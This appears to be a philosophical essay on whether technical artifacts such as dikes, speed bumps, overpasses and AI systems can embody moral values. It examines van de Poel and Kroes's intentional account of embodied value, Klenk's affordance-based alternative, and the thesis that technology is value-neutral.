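Extrinsic final value is the important kind of value for the debate about technology, and not everyone agrees that it exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend it but reject Korsgaard's original argument for it. She had suggested that a thing can be good as an end because somebody takes an interest in it, so that the source of its value lies outside it. They reply that this confuses what gives a thing its value with the features we value it for. In chess, human conventions make some moves legal, but whether a particular move is legal depends on the position on the board. Similarly, our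 desires might give a thing its value even though we value it only for its own properties, and its value would then still be intrinsic.

They prefer examples in which we value a thing *for* its relations, such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana or a wilderness that no human has touched. People who idolize Diana don't simply find the dress useful, which counts against the objection that it is only a means to feeling connected with her. Similarly, we would still value the wilderness if we could never visit it.

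A more serious objection comes from W. D. Ross and others, who believe that only facts or states of affairs can be valuable for their own sake. On their view, the value belongs to the fact that Diana's dress exists. Her connection with the dress is part of this fact, so the value is intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this gets the explanation backwards. If the existence of the dress is valuable, that is because the dress is. Someone might also cherish the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. They suspect that philosophers favor facts because those philosophers think of value as what we should prefer or promote. We do prefer and promote states of affairs, but we also protect, admire and cherish things.

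If Ross is right that only facts can have value, no artifact can embody any. Van de Poel and Kroes assume in a footnote that objects can have value, without arguing for it, since the neutrality thesis would otherwise be obviously true. This assumption is reasonable in a debate about technology. Ross's view would apply equally to paintings and forests, so it cannot be what people mean when they say that technology in particular is neutral. Still, no example of a valuable artifact will persuade a reader who shares Ross's view.

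Michael Zimmerman raises another difficulty by asking why a stamp's rarity should make it valuable for its own sake when another of its relational properties, making communication easier, does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and leave it to a theory of what is actually valuable. Anyone who claims that artifacts have extrinsic final value must likewise explain why some of an artifact's relations to people give it such value while its usefulness for everyday jobs does not.

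### Value and the right kind of reason

Van de Poel and Kroes use the link between values and reasons to recognize a value. Under their principle V, if something is valuable in some respect, people have reasons of a certain kind to respond to it positively. If there are no such reasons, the thing has no value.

The principle does not work in reverse, because a reason for a positive response to something, such as protecting it, need not come from its value. Suppose you promise to give a friend a vase tomorrow. You have a reason to protect the vase from thieves, but that reason comes from your promise and would be the same if the vase were hideous. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case, in which an evil demon threatens to make you suffer unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you an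 excellent reason to value the demon, but it does not make him good.

Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that the reasons have to come from the object itself. Disgust at Robert Moses's motives is a reason to disapprove of Moses, but we need a further reason to disapprove of his overpasses. Philosophers have not agreed on a general way to tell the right kind of reason from the wrong kind, however, so applying the test in difficult cases requires judgement.

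Some also doubt principle V. Krister Bykvist's counterexample is a world with happy egrets and nobody to welcome their happiness. This state of affairs seems good, but nobody could possibly welcome it, so it is odd to say that anyone has a reason to. The problem is less serious for artifacts, because a bridge or an app can exist alongside people who can respond to it.

### Is usefulness a value?

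Van de Poel and Kroes use principle V to argue that instrumental value may not be a value at all. If a knife's usefulness for cutting were a value, it would give people a reason for some positive response, presumably to use the knife. But someone with nothing to cut has no such reason. Wanting to cut something does not provide one either, they argue, following Joseph Raz, T. M. Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy, because merely wanting to do something is not a reason to do it. A person who wants to cut may well have a reason to, but the reason is whatever makes the cutting worthwhile. A knife can therefore be useful without giving anyone a reason to use it, so its usefulness is not a value.

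Van de Poel and Kroes develop the argument in an appendix, using an analysis by the philosopher Maarten Franssen, on which a knife is good if its features make a person's wish to cut a reason to use it. Franssen thought that instrumental value fails to be a value because using something is not a positive response. Van de Poel and Kroes reject this explanation, since using a thing takes effort, and people also buy, keep and maintain good knives. They argue instead that the reason to use the knife comes from a general requirement of rationality, that anyone who wants something should take suitable means to it. Like the reason to guard the promised vase, it does not come from the object.

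The argument does show that being good for a purpose is not always a value. A thumbscrew may be excellent for torturing people, but that gives nobody a reason to use it or look after it.

It is much less convincing when the purpose is a good one. Someone who has to cut bread for hungry children has a reason to cut it, whatever they want. Rationality requires them to take a suitable means, but it doesn't explain why they should pick up the sharp knife and not the blunt one. They should pick it up because it is sharp, which is a fact about the knife. So at least part of the reason comes from the object, unlike in the vase example, where nothing about the vase matters. Van de Poel and Kroes also can't object that the knife provides reasons only in some circumstances, because they later allow that an artifact embodying a value may need the right circumstances to realize it.

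They could reply that the knife only passes on the value of feeding the children and adds none of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that, in a sense, a means adds nothing to the value in the world. If each thing in a long chain is good only because it leads to the next, all the value comes from the last thing, and a shorter route to it would lose nothing. But the entry also says that this does not entitle us to claim that means are not good in any respectable sense. The fairest conclusion seems to be that the knife can be good as a means even if it adds no value of its own.

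If the knife argument fails, what follows depends on what instrumental value is. In *Instrumental value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002) argued, contrary to the usual opinion, that if instrumental value is a kind of value, it is a kind of extrinsic final value. If he is right, every tool that is good for a worthwhile purpose has some extrinsic final value, so it would be fairly easy to show that artifacts can have value of this kind. The only claim left to discuss would be that they can't have *moral* value of this kind. Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enameled frying pan makes the idea less strange than it sounds, since people may value such a pan for its own sake, but only if it is useful.

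If instrumental value is instead real but derived from the end the artifact serves, most believers in neutrality already accept that artifacts have it, so their thesis does not deny it. Van de Poel and Kroes mention this simpler reason for setting instrumental value aside before they discuss the knife, and it is enough for their purpose.

If the knife argument fails, however, a defender of neutrality can say that a smoke detector is valuable only as a means to safety. Van de Poel and Kroes can no longer reply that being a means is not a way of being valuable, so they need examples of artifacts whose value is more than that of a good means.

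### Four attempts at the neutrality thesis

The most general form of the thesis, which van de Poel and Kroes call N, is that technology is morally neutral. This is too vague to assess, so they take technology to be a collection of technical artifacts and count something as morally neutral if and only if it embodies no moral values. Designers care whether an artifact can embody values, so the next version, N1, is that technical artifacts *cannot* embody moral values.

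N1 does not specify which of the four kinds of value it is about. Setting aside instrumental value leaves two possibilities. One is N2′, the claim that technical artifacts cannot embody moral *intrinsic* final values. It is hard to see how N2′ could be false. An artifact is an artifact only through its relations to people, so a value that depended only on intrinsic properties would belong to it only as a physical object. Van de Poel and Kroes add that philosophers generally assume that physical objects, as such, have no intrinsic value. Moore is an exception, since he thought that beauty was intrinsic, and a vase can be beautiful. But beauty is not a moral value, and a natural object with exactly the same shape and color would be just as beautiful. N2′ may well be true, but we learn nothing about technology from it.

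N2″ is the claim that technical artifacts cannot embody moral *extrinsic* final values. The most familiar examples of extrinsic final value are irrelevant here, because nobody *designed* the value into the artifact. A car from the 1920s may be valuable for its own sake because so few are left. The guillotine that killed Louis XVI may have historical value, and a mother's wedding ring matters to her child because it was hers. If the executioner had used another guillotine of the same design, that one would be famous instead. A manufacturer can decide to make only fifty cars, but their rarity would still not be part of each car's design. These examples therefore don't help an engineer who wants to build privacy into an app.

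So van de Poel and Kroes have to limit which of an artifact's relations count, including its function but leaving out its fame.

### The resultance base

They borrow Dancy's distinction between the features that generate a value and the conditions that allow them to do so. The distinction follows from his view that the same feature can make one thing good and another bad. Strandberg gives an example in *Particularism and Supervenience*. An action may be right because it causes pleasure, but if the action is a public punishment that pleases onlookers, their pleasure does not help to make it right and may even count against it.

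Dancy calls the features from which a value results its *resultance base*. The *supervenience base* also includes everything else whose presence or absence would have made a difference. In the example, the pleasure belongs to the resultance base, while the fact that the action is not a punishment belongs only to the supervenience base.

Dancy limited the resultance base to intrinsic properties. Van de Poel and Kroes cannot do the same, because that would leave out the artifact's function and bring them back to N2′. They make two changes:

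- The base may include relational properties that define the artifact, but not relations that it has only because of the particular context in which people use it.
- The properties that count are those designed into the particular artifact, not the minimum that anything needs in order to be a technical artifact. That minimum would matter for a question about technology in general, but they want to know whether designers can give specific artifacts specific values.

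A life jacket's foam, straps and function of keeping people afloat are designed properties, so they can belong to the resultance base. The water's temperature and whether the wearer fastens the straps can determine whether anyone survives, but they do not alter the design, so they belong only to the wider supervenience base. If the jacket later becomes famous because an admiral wore it, its fame is not part of the resultance base either.

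Strandberg objects that Dancy never explains what resultance is. Dancy describes it only with words such as "make", "because" and "in virtue of", which themselves need explaining, and he admits that he has no clear way to separate what makes something right from what merely enables it to be right. Strandberg prefers to look for the smallest set of features that guarantees the moral property, which may include conditions that Dancy would treat as mere enablers. In the case of the life jacket, the features that guarantee somebody's safety would have to include the fastened straps and perhaps the water temperature. A defender of neutrality could then say that safety comes from the whole situation, not from the jacket.

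Van de Poel and Kroes stipulate the boundary, placing designed properties in the resultance base and leaving the context of use outside it. This is clearer than Dancy's version, but it reflects their interest in design rather than a discovery about value. It is easiest to justify if we take an embodied value to be a *potential*. The designed properties of a life jacket cannot guarantee that it will save anyone, but they may be enough to make it capable of saving people who wear it properly.

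### What it would take to refute N3

The final version, N3, is that an artifact's designed properties cannot form the resultance base of moral extrinsic final values. Unlike N2′, N3 does not follow simply from what an artifact is, and the rare cars and famous guillotines that are counterexamples to N2″ are not counterexamples to N3.

N3 is a weaker claim than N1. If artifacts cannot embody moral values of any kind, then their designed properties cannot be the source of this particular kind. A counterexample to N3 would therefore refute N1 as well, so van de Poel and Kroes have not replaced their opponents' thesis with one that is easier to attack. Such a counterexample would also contradict Peterson and Spahn's claim that artifacts have at most instrumental value. It would not refute Pitt's weak version, which allows for artifacts that embody a great many values.

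Denying N3 means accepting that artifacts can have moral value for their own sake because of properties that people designed into them, and that designers can therefore create such value. It does not imply that all artifacts have such value, and an ordinary bread knife may well have none. It also does not imply that an artifact with this value will do any good in practice, since that depends on the whole supervenience base, including what users do. For example, a life jacket could embody safety even if it stays in its locker while the ship sinks.

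## The two conditions for embodying a value

Van de Poel and Kroes believe that many familiar artifacts refute the neutrality thesis, and they draw a general definition from their examples. A technical artifact embodies a value V if its designed properties can achieve or further V in suitable circumstances because people designed it for V.

The definition requires that people designed x for V and that x can further V. It also links these two conditions by requiring that the designers' efforts be part of the reason why x can further V.

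On the dual nature account, functions have much the same structure, since they also combine a purpose with a capacity. So anyone who accepts that artifacts have functions has less reason to find embodied values mysterious.

### Purpose, capacity and the link between them

To design x for V, designers must at least try to make x able to further V. Merely wishing for this is not enough, but the attempt does not have to succeed. Designers may also optimize x for V, try to prevent uses that would destroy V, or adapt x to the circumstances in which people usually have reason to care about V. They need not follow any special method. According to van de Poel and Kroes, designing for values is probably as old as designing itself, even if the emphasis on moral values is recent.

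Without this condition, an artifact would embody every value or disvalue that anyone could use it to further. When van de Poel extended the account to AI in 2020, he gave the example of a bread knife. Someone could kill with it, but its designers made it for cutting bread, so it does not embody the disvalue of killing.

Ignoring the designers and judging an artifact by what most users do with it would not help much. In his chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's volume, Maarten Franssen imagines that criminals commit all their violence with guns, and that guns are also the only weapon the police have, though they avoid firing them. Most uses of guns would then be criminal, but Franssen thinks it would still be perverse to let the criminals' behavior determine the moral status of the guns the police carry.

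The condition that x can further V rules out failed attempts. The designers of a badly made pacemaker wanted to save lives, but if the device is likely to kill its wearer, nobody has a reason to cherish it, even if we admire the designers' intention. Miller gives the example of a danger sign that flashes so much that it distracts drivers from the danger. If trying were enough, designers could put any value they liked into a product by working toward it.

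The same holds for disvalues. Franssen considers an instrument of torture so incompetently designed that it cannot hurt anyone, and doubts that we could call it a bad artifact. On most accounts of artifacts, it would not even be an instrument of torture, because designers must succeed at least partly to make the kind of thing they intended.

The pacemaker fails because of its design. A device can also fail because it is a faulty copy of a good design, as when one pacemaker of an excellent model leaves the factory with a cracked casing. It seems natural to say that the model embodies the patient's well-being but this device does not. Franssen judges kinds of artifacts and sets worn or broken specimens aside. Miller, following Winner, allows that a value can belong to a whole type of technology or only to particular examples of it. Moses's bridges would be such particular examples, since overpasses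 in general don't keep out buses. The definition works for both types and individual artifacts, as long as we specify which one x is.

An artifact must be able to further V in suitable circumstances, but not in every circumstance. Miller holds that a gun floating in outer space is value-neutral, because it has no context of use and there is nobody to evaluate it. Under the definition, however, a life jacket in outer space still embodies safety, because it could save someone who wore it in the water.

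Van de Poel and Kroes add the word "because" only in their final version. They give no example of why it is needed, but we can construct one. Suppose a car company paints its cars a bright color to protect pedestrians, but the color has no effect. To save money, the company also uses thinner metal for the hood, which happens to crumple when it hits someone and prevents serious injuries. The company designed the car for pedestrian safety, and the car does further it, but only thanks to the thinner metal. It would be odd to say that the company had succeeded in designing safety into the car.

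The link between the two conditions makes the definition harder to apply. We need to know what the designers wanted and what the artifact does, and we also need evidence that what they wanted helps to explain what it does.

### Values that are part of the function

A sea dike prevents the land behind it from flooding. Legal norms and engineers' design methods for dikes start from the safety of the people who live there. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore think that safety is what a dike is for, not just something people can achieve with it, and that we could equally well describe its function as providing safety from floods. An artifact's function results from its designed properties, so a value that is part of the function does too.

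They contrast the dike with a knife, whose function is to cut. Cutting bread may contribute to health or survival, but these are not part of the knife's function, and it was not designed for them.

Speed bumps resemble dikes. Their function is to slow cars down in places such as residential streets, for the sake of traffic safety. Van de Poel and Kroes also apply their principle that a valuable thing gives people reasons to respond to it favorably. A driver who speeds over the bump because he enjoys a bumpy ride is not responding to it properly. Van de Poel and Kroes agree that drivers should slow down in a residential street anyway, but believe the bump gives them an additional reason to do so. On a racetrack, the proper response to a bump might be to take it as fast and as skillfully as possible. Van de Poel and Kroes attribute this difference to the context, which can affect whether a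 value comes about even when the bump's design stays the same.

Finally, they consider a hygrometer, which measures humidity. A museum can use one to protect valuable paintings, but that is not the function of hygrometers, and people who use them for something else do nothing improper. A curator who ignores the readings and lets the paintings decay may be failing to respond properly to the paintings, but not to the hygrometer. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that hygrometers, unlike dikes, do not embody final values. They add that if "museum hygrometers" existed, their function might be to protect paintings.

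### Does the difference depend on the description?

The remark about museum hygrometers raises a problem. If a new name is enough to give an instrument a value, the value seems to come from the description. We could describe a dike as a bank of earth that holds back water, without mentioning anyone's safety, and a kitchen knife as a tool for feeding people. Under these descriptions, the knife would have a value as part of its function and the dike would not.

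Engineers can correctly describe the same device in more than one way. Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, argues that a full description of a device refers to its structure, behavior and function, and also to people's actions and goals. A shorter physical or chemical description leaves out the actions and goals, while one in terms of people's intentions leaves out the structure and behavior. "Holds back water" and "keeps people safe" could both be shortened versions of the same full description of a dike. So safety may still be relevant to a dike's function even though we can describe the dike without mentioning it. But a full description of a knife also includes people's goals, so we need another way to distinguish knives from dikes.

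Franssen's discussion of weapons suggests that an artifact's functional requirements may not reveal its purpose. He considers landmines that jump about a meter into the air before they explode, to cause wounds that are difficult to treat. The functional requirements could state only that the device must rise to a certain height before exploding, which sounds harmless. Conversely, a requirement that a knife cut easily through human skin sounds sinister, but the customer may want a scalpel.

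Franssen replies that functional requirements translate what the customer needs, and that designers have to understand the need to translate it correctly. For example, they must know whether half a meter or two meters would work just as well for the landmine. A designer therefore can't remove the purpose by describing it in neutral words.

The difference between dikes and knives is principled if we ask which values guided the design choices, instead of which words appear in a statement of the function. Engineers cannot decide how high a dike should be without considering how much flood risk is acceptable for the people behind it, so safety guides the design. A knife maker has to know what the knife will cut, but usually does not need to consider whether the meal will be healthy.

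This makes the difference less sharp than van de Poel and Kroes's examples suggest. A kitchen knife whose manufacturer rounded off the tip to reduce injuries would embody safety to some extent. A hygrometer with an alarm that sounds when the air becomes harmful to canvas would differ from an ordinary one in design as well as in name. The difficult case is a pair of physically identical hygrometers, one designed for museums and the other for general use. The definition can treat them differently because it refers to the designers' purposes. Rewording the function will not settle whether it should, because that is a question about intentions.

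### Values that are not part of the function

An artifact can also embody a value that is separate from its function. The function of a chemical plant is to produce chemicals. When we call the plant safe, we mean that its designers intended it to be safe and that accidents are unlikely if people run it properly, not only that its staff are careful. Van de Poel and Kroes give the similar examples of a light bulb designed to use little energy and a computer game designed to interest both girls and boys.

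They treat the Long Island overpasses the same way. Building an overpass unusually low does not change its function, but according to Winner, Moses intended the low bridges to exclude Black New Yorkers, and they did. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that the overpasses embody the disvalue of racism.

Van de Poel and Kroes know that historians dispute Winner's story about Moses, and the two accept it only for the sake of argument. This is legitimate because, as Heyndels points out, even a possible counterexample would refute the claim that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values. An official could surely do what Winner said Moses did. The example would not show how often this happens, but van de Poel and Kroes make no claim about that.

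A more serious objection is that we disapprove of Moses's intention, not the bridges. Van de Poel and Kroes reply that we can disapprove of both. If the bridges had been high enough for buses, we would still have a reason to condemn Moses, but not the bridges. They say the same would be true of the gas chambers of the Nazi camps if these had been unable to kill anyone.

Franssen is more cautious about intentions. He thinks they affect an artifact's moral status only if they influence its functional requirements. The Allies developed the atomic bomb to help defeat a murderous regime. Nazi Germany would have developed one for a very different purpose, but the design task would have been roughly the same. Franssen therefore denies that the Allied bomb would have been a good artifact and the German one a bad artifact, even though the decision to develop the German bomb would have been wrong.

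This restriction fits the word "because" in van de Poel and Kroes's definition. Suppose that engineers had chosen the height of the overpasses only to save money, and that Moses was pleased to discover that buses could not pass. The effect and Moses's attitude would be the same, but his attitude would not explain the height. Under the definition, the bridges would not meet the conditions for embodying racism. The dispute about Shapiro's testimony therefore matters to the moral status of the actual bridges, even though the argument against neutrality does not depend on it.

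### Is a dike more than a means to safety?

Van de Poel and Kroes still need an artifact that is valuable for its own sake, and it is not clear that the dike is one. They argue that safety is a final value and that the dike's function is to provide it. But safety can be valuable for its own sake even if the dike is valuable only because it provides safety. If the sea retreated permanently, someone might want to keep the dike as a monument, but otherwise there would be no reason to maintain it. This is what we would expect if the dike were a means to safety.

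The additional reason that a speed bump supposedly gives drivers is also doubtful. A bump may warn a driver that somebody considered the street dangerous, but then it is only evidence of danger, and the reason to slow down comes from the people who might get hurt. On a private road with nobody around, the bump seems to give a driver no reason to slow down except to avoid damaging the car. Van de Poel and Kroes could reply that these are not normal circumstances, but if the reason disappears whenever nobody is at risk, it probably came from the people at risk. They themselves say that neglecting the paintings in a museum is an improper response to the paintings, not to the hygrometer. A critic can likewise say that speeding past a school is an improper response to the children rather than to the bump.

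The gas chambers are a more convincing example. We would have reason to abhor a gas chamber even if nobody could use it again, and even if it had been built but never used. Our reaction does not seem to depend only on its usefulness for killing. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest that the intention behind the Long Island overpasses gives them a meaning or symbolic value, and this explanation seems to fit the gas chambers better. Their disvalue would be extrinsic, like the value of Lincoln's pen, but would come from the purpose of the design rather than from a famous event.

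The best evidence against neutrality may therefore concern disvalues. Franssen observes that it is easy to think of clearly bad artifacts but hard to think of clearly good ones, although he argues that this asymmetry is limited. Defenders of neutrality could respond that even our horror at an unused gas chamber is directed at the people who built it. Van de Poel and Kroes have shown that we react differently to a gas chamber that could kill people and one that could not, but they have not ruled out other explanations for the difference.

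This uncertainty matters less to designers. To design for safety, they only need to be able to give a product the capacity to make people who use it properly safer than a worse design would. Dikes and chemical plants show that this is possible. Someone who thinks embodied values are instrumental can accept this and still use the definition.

### Are the conditions necessary?

In a footnote, van de Poel and Kroes say that their conditions are sufficient for embodying a value and leave open whether they are also necessary. They need only sufficient conditions to refute the neutrality thesis.

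But if the conditions are only sufficient, an artifact could fail to meet them and still embody a value in some other way. In that case, Van de Poel and Kroes's claim that hygrometers don't embody final values doesn't follow from their definition alone.

In 2020, van de Poel wrote that both conditions must be met, which makes them necessary as well. This allowed him to conclude that a bread knife does not embody killing and that a badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being. He did not argue separately for this change, and the case for it is stronger for one condition than for the other.

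An artifact can plausibly embody a value only if it can further that value. A pacemaker likely to kill people gives them no reason to respond to it favorably, so by van de Poel and Kroes's principle it is not valuable in this respect. Van de Poel's later claim that an AI system can lose a value depends on this condition. If a system could embody safety without being able to further it, losing this ability would not prove that the system no longer embodied safety.

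The condition that people must have designed the artifact for the value is more controversial. If this condition is necessary, a recommender system that spreads falsehoods does not embody a disvalue unless someone designed it to spread them. The same would be true of the buildings that, as Winner pointed out, exclude disabled people through neglect. If the condition is only sufficient, one can accept van de Poel and Kroes's case against neutrality and still believe that such buildings embody a disvalue.

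### Intended, embodied and realized value

Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish three things that "the value of a design" could mean. The *intended value* is the one that the designers want to put into the artifact and hope to see in practice. The *embodied value* is the one that the artifact can further because they designed it for that value. The *realized value* is the one that actually comes about when people use it. These can differ:

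| Case | Value or disvalue | Intended? | Embodied? | Realized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dike holds during a storm | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A life jacket stays in its locker while the ship sinks | Safety | Yes | Yes | No |
| A badly made pacemaker kills its wearer | Well-being | Yes | No | No |
| A murderer uses a bread knife | Killing | No | No | Yes |

The row about the knife assumes that the designers' purpose is a necessary condition.

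Van de Poel illustrated the difference between embodied and realized value with a self-driving car accident that kills several people. The accident does not show that the car is unsafe, since it may have happened in exceptional circumstances or through irregular use. He connected this with the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. Our reasons for approving of the car come from its designers if we judge it only by what they wanted, and may come from the passengers' behavior or bad luck if we judge it only by one trip. To evaluate the car itself, we need to know which values it embodies.

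The accident is still evidence. If similar accidents keep happening in normal use, it becomes hard to believe that the car embodies safety. A year without accidents is weak evidence of safety if people drove the car only on empty roads in good weather.

### Checking an artifact by using it properly

We can observe, at least to some extent, which values an artifact realizes, but we cannot directly observe an embodied value because it is a capacity. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest two ways to find out about it. One is to compare the values the artifact realizes in many contexts and infer what it is capable of. The other is to identify its embodied value with the value it realizes when people use it properly, according to its use plan. Engineers can then test whether a design embodies the intended value, for example by running a chemical plant according to its operating instructions and checking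 whether dangerous leaks remain rare.

Van de Poel and Kroes acknowledge that this test can err, because proper use can realize different values in different contexts. Drivers who slow down for a speed bump near a school make the street safer, but an ambulance driver who slows down for one on the road to a hospital may arrive too late to save a patient. Both are using the speed bump properly. The use plan does not determine which of these contexts we should consider when we ask what the bump embodies, so we still have to decide which circumstances are suitable.

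The test is also too easy to pass, because designers could write an eccentric use plan that hardly anyone will follow. Imagine a power saw without a guard, whose manual tells users to unplug it and wait a minute after every cut. People who did this might be safe, so the saw would pass the test. But most carpenters would ignore the manual, and some would lose fingers. Van de Poel and Kroes say that passing the test this way is hardly relevant to design for values, which ultimately aims to realize values in practice.

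They therefore hold designers responsible for trying to anticipate how people will actually use a product, and for checking afterwards which values it realizes. Sometimes designers have good reasons to ask people to change their habits. In other cases they should revise their idea of proper use to fit what people can reasonably be expected to do. Van de Poel and Kroes don't include this responsibility in their definition. It might be better if the definition required a use plan to be realistic before its results count as evidence of an embodied value. The manufacturer of the saw could then no longer claim that the saw embodies safety. But engineers would need evidence about users' behavior, as well as tests of the product, to find out which values they had built into it.

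Even with a realistic use plan, the test covers only part of the definition, because it can show that an artifact furthers a value when people use it properly, but not that anyone designed it for that value. The car with the cheap hood would pass a pedestrian safety test just as well as a car whose engineers designed it to protect pedestrians. To tell the two apart, we would need to consult the design records or ask the cars' designers.

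## Whether designers' intentions should count

If two cars protect pedestrians equally well, it may seem odd that we have to ask their designers which one embodies safety. The philosopher Michael Klenk raised a similar worry in 2020 about van de Poel and Kroes's definition of embodied value. He calls it the *intentional history account* because it makes an artifact's value depend partly on what its designers intended. Klenk argues that on this account an artifact's value cannot change in ways it should be able to, and that people often cannot find out what the value is. He proposes leaving intentions out and looking at what an artifact enables people to do.

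Klenk assumes that the account makes designers' intentions necessary for an artifact to embody a value. His objections therefore apply mainly to van de Poel's 2020 version, and the 2014 case against the neutrality thesis could hold even if they all succeeded.

### A value fixed at the start

Designers usually finish their work before anyone uses the product. If their intentions determine which values it can embody, then what users do with it seems irrelevant. On this view, a dike would still embody safety even if everyone had died. Klenk calls this the "original sin" objection. He agrees that an artifact's value does not depend only on use, but finds it implausible that use makes no difference.

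One might reply that the *Mona Lisa* would still be beautiful in an empty world. Klenk answers that this blurs the line between technology and art. People who believe technology is value-neutral think a tool's value has something to do with its use, and Klenk wants an account that explains why this seems right.

But Klenk does not think an artifact's value depends on its actual use either. He imagines a 3D printer making an AK-47 on a remote planet where nobody will ever fire it, and holds that the rifle still enables killing. If the rifle's value depended on what people actually did with it, the neutrality thesis would be true. Both accounts therefore tie an artifact's value to its possible uses, but disagree about whether the designers' purposes determine which of those uses count.

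Klenk also asks whose intentions count, since a product usually has several designers who may want different things. This is easier to answer, because under the definition an intention counts only if it helps to explain why the artifact can further the value. Two purposes may explain the same feature, but the definition allows an artifact to embody more than one value.

Klenk raises a more serious objection, which is that the account doesn't allow an artifact to gain a new value. People often use things in ways their makers never considered. In *reinterpretation*, they give a thing a new meaning with little or no physical change, as with graffiti. In *adaptation*, they also use it contrary to its intended purpose, as when people play religious sermons on portable cassette players. In *reinvention*, they change its structure too, as owners of low-rider cars do. Any of these changes might lead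 a thing to further happiness instead of safety, but its intentional history would stay the same, because nobody can change what the designers once intended. The account allows an artifact only to lose its value, when it can no longer further that value.

Values themselves may change as well. Tollon (2021) gives a possible example in *Artifacts and affordances*. Soldiers have traditionally shown courage by risking their lives for what they thought was right. Drone operators can still show moral courage by refusing an illegal order, but they face hardly any physical danger, so the military may come to understand courage differently. Klenk would say that designers who once built a training course to develop courage intended nothing about this newer kind. But if they designed the course for courage, whatever courage requires, we only have to check whether the course still develops courage. The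 objection works only if the designers had one particular conception of courage in mind.

### Identical copies

Klenk also doubts that we can find out what designers intended. Nobody can perceive an intention, and a single design choice can have many explanations. Designers may use wood because it is cheap, local, pleasant to touch or free of the health risks of another material. Van de Poel suggested to Klenk that design briefs and lists of requirements could settle such questions, and Klenk accepts that these documents help when they survive.

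The long dispute about Moses's bridges shows that the difficulty is real, but it is not evidence that the definition is false, because an artifact could have a value that nobody can detect. The difficulty is also much smaller for engineers, who generally know what they are designing for and can apply the definition to their own work, than for a regulator who has to judge a company's product.

Klenk's next case poses a problem even when designers document their intentions. A designer records her intentions for a prototype. Someone else then copies the prototype exactly but records very different intentions for the copies. The prototype and the copies are physically identical, yet on the intentional history account they may embody different values.

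Identical things can differ in value, so a difference in value between them isn't absurd in itself. Lincoln's pen differs in value from an exact copy, and Klenk accepts that artifacts have extrinsic value. His account also allows identical objects to differ if their surroundings do. For example, a mailbox lets people send letters only where they know what it is.

The best argument against making intentions necessary is that it seems wrong for identical things to differ in value when the same people can use them in the same way. Suppose two companies independently arrive at the same car hood, one to protect pedestrians and the other to save metal. A pedestrian has just as much reason to be glad of either hood. Van de Poel and Kroes themselves hold that a value gives people reasons to respond favorably to the thing that has it. If the reasons are the same, it is hard to see why only one hood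 should embody safety.

Tollon endorses Klenk's objections and adds another. He argues that if designers' intentions are what matter, the values seem to be in the designers' heads, and it makes little sense to say that the technology embodies them. This objection is less convincing than Klenk's, because on the dual nature account an artifact's function also depends on what people intended, but still belongs to the artifact. Klenk himself makes a similar point in defending his own view. When van de Poel objected that the affordance account locates value in affordances instead of in artifacts, Klenk answered that one could equally say that the intentional history account locates it in intentions, which he thought would be odd.

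### Klenk's affordance account

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, but a surface that is knee-high for an adult may be too high for a child. The designer Don Norman made a similar point about chairs, which strong people can lift but weaker people may not be able to. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the user.

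Klenk uses this idea to define embodied value. An artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if and only if:

- *x* affords an ability *A* to a set of subjects *S* in conditions *C*; and
- there is reason to respond positively to *A*, if *V* is a positive value, or negatively to *A*, if it is a negative one.

The definition does not refer to designers. An AK-47 enables people to kill easily, in the sense that someone who chose to kill with it would probably succeed. We have moral reasons to oppose this ability, so Klenk concludes that the rifle is morally bad, whatever its designers intended. The definition needs a small repair, because nothing in it connects *A* and *V*. A comfortable chair enables people to rest, which is good, but that does not make it embody privacy. Presumably the reason to welcome or oppose the ability has to come from *V*.

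Klenk supports the account with a five-step argument:

1. Artifacts embody affordances.
2. Affordances are response-dependent properties.
3. So artifacts embody response-dependent properties.
4. Response-dependent properties are values.
5. Therefore, artifacts embody values.

Few people would deny that a chair affords sitting, so step 1 is uncontroversial. Klenk defines a response-dependent property as one that depends on attributes of both the object and its context. Such a property can be objective. A tomato is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so it stays red in a dark cupboard. Similarly, the local tools in Greenland were suitable for hunting even though the Europeans stranded there did not know how to hunt with them.

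Step 4 is false as stated. Whether a person can lift a chair depends on both the chair and the person, but being liftable is not a value. Klenk defends the weaker claim that some affordances *have* value, including value for their own sake. He compares them to character traits. Truthfulness is useful, but it also seems good for its own sake, even in someone who never gets the chance to show it. Klenk suggests that an armchair's capacity to make people comfortable may likewise be good for its own sake.

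The comparison between an armchair and truthfulness is doubtful. We may value truthfulness for its own sake because it shows that a person cares about the truth, but an armchair doesn't care about anyone's comfort. Enabling people to be comfortable seems good only because comfort is good. Van de Poel and Kroes's dike example has the same problem, since a dike may be valuable only as a means to safety. Peterson and Spahn could accept everything Klenk says about affordances and still hold that artifacts have only instrumental value. Leaving out designers' intentions therefore makes it easier to find out which values an artifact embodies, but does not provide a better argument against the view that artifacts are value-neutral.

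Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject an assumption that Klenk and van de Poel share, that "embedding" correctly describes how values relate to technology. They distinguish two concepts of AI. On the first, AI consists of computational artifacts, which are a different kind of thing from values, so nobody can add values to them. On the second, AI consists of sociotechnical systems, which depend on people and social rules as well as artifacts. AI and values are then both social, but "embedding" still misdescribes how they are related. This may be a good reason to avoid the metaphor, but both Klenk's and van de Poel's accounts can do without it. Klenk takes "Hans embodies kindness" to mean that Hans is kind. In the same way, an artifact that embodies safety is a safe artifact, and the question is what makes it safe.

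### Killing with a spoon

An artifact can enable many actions that nobody has in mind. Klenk discusses a 2008 short film, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a man murders someone with a spoon over many years. Killing is therefore one of a spoon's affordances, but we don't want to conclude that a spoon is as bad as an AK-47. If every affordance gives an artifact a value, each artifact will have a vast number of values, as Pitt's weak version of neutrality predicts.

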